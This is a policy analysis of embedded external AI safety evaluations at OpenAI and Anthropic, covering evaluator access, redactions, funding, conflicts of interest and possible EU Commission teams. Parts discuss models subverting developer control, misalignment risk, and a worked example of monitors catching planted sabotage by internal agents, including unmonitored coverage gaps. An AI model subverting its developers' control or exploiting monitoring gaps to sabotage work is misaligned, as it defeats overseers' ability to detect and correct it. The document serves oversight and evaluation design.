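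METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens this to contract work.

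Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Starting small is reasonable when outsiders will work close to unreleased models. Transluce and OpenAI plan a deeper assessment for early 2027 but have not settled the details.

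### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence so far of what deeper access changes, although METR did not have the same access as an employee for any of them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report by Anthropic, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not support it. For example, Anthropic relied on a small survey about its use of the model and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report.

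For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that the misalignment risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

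The private evidence therefore did not change the overall verdict, but it made the reasons for it less reassuring. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do serious harm, the next model may be unsafe.

METR saw much more for its November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic gave it extensive unpublished data as well as the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

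In a companion assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and thought the August report had understated it. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company cited its expectations for future models, not observations of current ones, so the timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

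Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's estimate largely on trust. They at least know that Anthropic redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, because METR had the right to disclose both.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. The reviews did produce unwelcome criticism. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favour, though a veto can influence what evaluators write even if the company never uses it.

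### Who decides what the public learns?

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Embedded evaluators can change this only to the extent that their contracts allow them to publish.

| Evaluation | What the evaluators see | What the company can keep out of the public report |
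|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR, November | The private report and extensive other data | Any non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models with their full reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
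| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The restrictions in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce are much broader, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is "non-public". The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also a serious restriction, since access to those models is one of the main reasons to work inside the company. Transluce can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is not a public authority.

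Apollo Research also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before it can publish anything based on conversations with staff, unless it can establish the fact independently. This prevents an engineer's careless remark from being reported as company policy, but it also lets OpenAI hold back the candid comments that interviews are meant to produce. Apollo Research can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

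Much of the information companies want to hide loses value over time. A training method that gives a company a lead may be common knowledge a year later, so a redaction could expire on a fixed date unless the company justifies an extension. If evidence must stay secret for longer, a second evaluator could read it in full and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

OpenAI receives Transluce's report before publication, so the Commission may also be able to obtain the unredacted text by sending OpenAI a formal request for information. But if companies expected such requests to be routine, some would admit fewer evaluators or show them less. It would be better to agree in advance which findings go to the AI Office.

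### Who pays, and who chooses?

Anthropic's first named partner was the consultancy Accenture. Constantin reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years. If all of that is for evaluation, it comes to at least $200 million a year, about twice AISI's budget. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the arrangement appears to break the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

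Anthropic itself wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. A pool would not be hard to fund. A 0.1% levy on a provider's turnover of €10 billion would raise €10 million a year, more than three times the annual cost of the Commission's technical assistance contracts. It would be harder to find a body to distribute the money that the companies do not control.

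Constantin contrasts Anthropic's arrangement with European product testing, where the bodies that certify products have no commercial stake in them. But manufacturers normally pay those bodies' fees, so Europe has not fully solved the problem either.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. This removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still approves each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These concerns are legitimate, but a company could use them as a pretext for keeping out a critic. An outside body could review rejections, or the company could be required to give its reasons in writing.

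Donations can also create conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through billionaires, charitable foundations and staff who move between the two. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

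Bak-Coleman also dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims", and so disagrees with many of these evaluators about the risks as well as the money. The objection about job offers holds regardless of which side is right about the risks.

### Growing close to the host

People who share an office for months tend to come to like each other, and evaluators may start to see the company's compromises as its engineers do. Evaluators also depend on the company for future access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this dependence, since a company can reward a favourable report with more access without paying anyone.

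METR's reviews are some evidence against the fear. METR criticised Anthropic in May, got deeper access later in the year, and criticised it again. But nobody can see the criticisms that evaluators decide to leave out, and a less patient company might have stopped inviting METR after the first review.

Replacing evaluators regularly would limit personal ties, but newcomers need time to learn how a company's systems work. A six-week pilot is too short to replace anyone. For longer placements, the organisation could leave the team in place and have colleagues who have never worked at the company decide the final wording. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols cover, would make a job with the host less tempting.

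Bak-Coleman notes that the idea comes from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work at power plants. The American regulator employs those inspectors, so a plant operator cannot choose one who seems friendly or end the arrangement after a bad report.

### Could the Commission send its own evaluators?

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. Having the EU both choose and pay the teams would remove most of the conflicts described above. Article 92 is a possible basis for placing them there, because the Commission can demand every level of access that a provider's employees have.

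Placing evaluators inside a company could work for an investigation with a clear purpose. The Commission could order an evaluation of a particular model and appoint a team to work on site for, say, three months, since the rules set no maximum period. Article 92 is a poor basis for a permanent team because a request has to state its purpose, and "in case something goes wrong" would hardly be an adequate one.

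A team sent under Article 92 might also miss much of what makes embedding useful. The Commission has only a weak claim to evaluate models that are not yet on the market. Access to a model does not obviously include a right to interview the people who built it, although the Commission can send the provider written questions. Most of the leading companies are based in the United States, where EU officials cannot enter a building without permission.

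A provider could, however, invite evaluators in. During a structured dialogue about a systemic risk, it could offer to host a team as one of its commitments, and the Commission could then make those commitments binding. It is debatable whether hosting evaluators counts as reducing a risk, but a company under investigation might prefer it to a fine.

Staffing would be a problem in any case. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI. If the Commission sent that many to each of five companies, it would need 30 people, or about three-quarters of the AI Office's safety unit.

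### What turns access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how outside evaluators can produce useful results. An evaluator who spends months in a company may come away with a strong impression that its staff are careful, but a regulator cannot do much with that impression, and the company's critics have no reason to believe it.

The best answer so far is to test specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state why they believe a model is safe, and that evaluators try to verify or refute each statement and publish the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. That claim is too vague to test directly, so evaluators and the company would have to break it into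 more specific ones.

Suppose a company made a more precise claim, that its monitors catch 95% of serious sabotage by internal agents. An evaluator could plant 60 realistic cases of sabotage and count how many the monitors catch. If they caught 57, the measured rate would be 95%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%. The evaluator would also need to check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, which an outsider who tested only the monitors would not see. If 10% of the agents' work ran on systems without monitoring, and sabotage was equally likely everywhere, the company would catch only about 86% of the sabotage (0.9 × 0.95).

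For the result to be usable, the evaluator should choose the test cases and the logs, since a company that selects the logs can leave out embarrassing ones. Both sides should agree beforehand what result would refute the claim. The report should also list any access the company refused. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

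Some disagreements will remain even with perfect data. When OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes, which treats the model as capable but unwilling. Martino Lena finds this defensible but points out that it is a choice about which error to prefer. Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where providers make such choices. Embedded evaluators could help by reporting these choices separately from their measurements.

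*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence. Closer access helps with the science only if evaluators have tests worth running. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people, for example if a company could cite the evaluators working on its premises whenever someone questioned its safety.

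Apollo Research fears that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on a company's decisions. To give them more influence, a company could commit in advance to delaying a training run if evaluators refute a particular claim. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the provider the evidence against it. The Commission could use an embedded evaluator's confidential account to decide where to look, but it should then repeat the important tests under its own powers, so that it has results it can disclose.

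### The questions for January 2027

The AI Office is choosing participants for its January workshop on the basis of written proposals, and particularly wants to hear from people who have done embedded evaluations or are about to. The European Commission has published a list of questions, which it says is not exhaustive:

- **Qualifications:** What should embedded evaluators know beyond what other external evaluators need? How can anyone judge their record if much of their work is confidential? Should there be public grades, and who should award them?
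- **Access:** Which internal models, training data, logs, monitoring systems and incident records should evaluators see? Should they stay continuously, for a fixed term or at intervals? Who settles a dispute if they want to widen the investigation?
- **Transparency:** What may evaluators publish about their findings, their terms and any access they were refused? On what grounds may a provider redact or delay a report, and for how long? How should a report show what is missing?

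Participants may also discuss which systemic risks suit this approach and whether evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods, but the question of who should pay is not on the list. METR's November review is a good model for handling redactions, since METR could disclose whether they affected its conclusions. Disputes over access will be harder to settle, because OpenAI decides each request itself and evaluators can appeal only to its executives or the board's safety committee.
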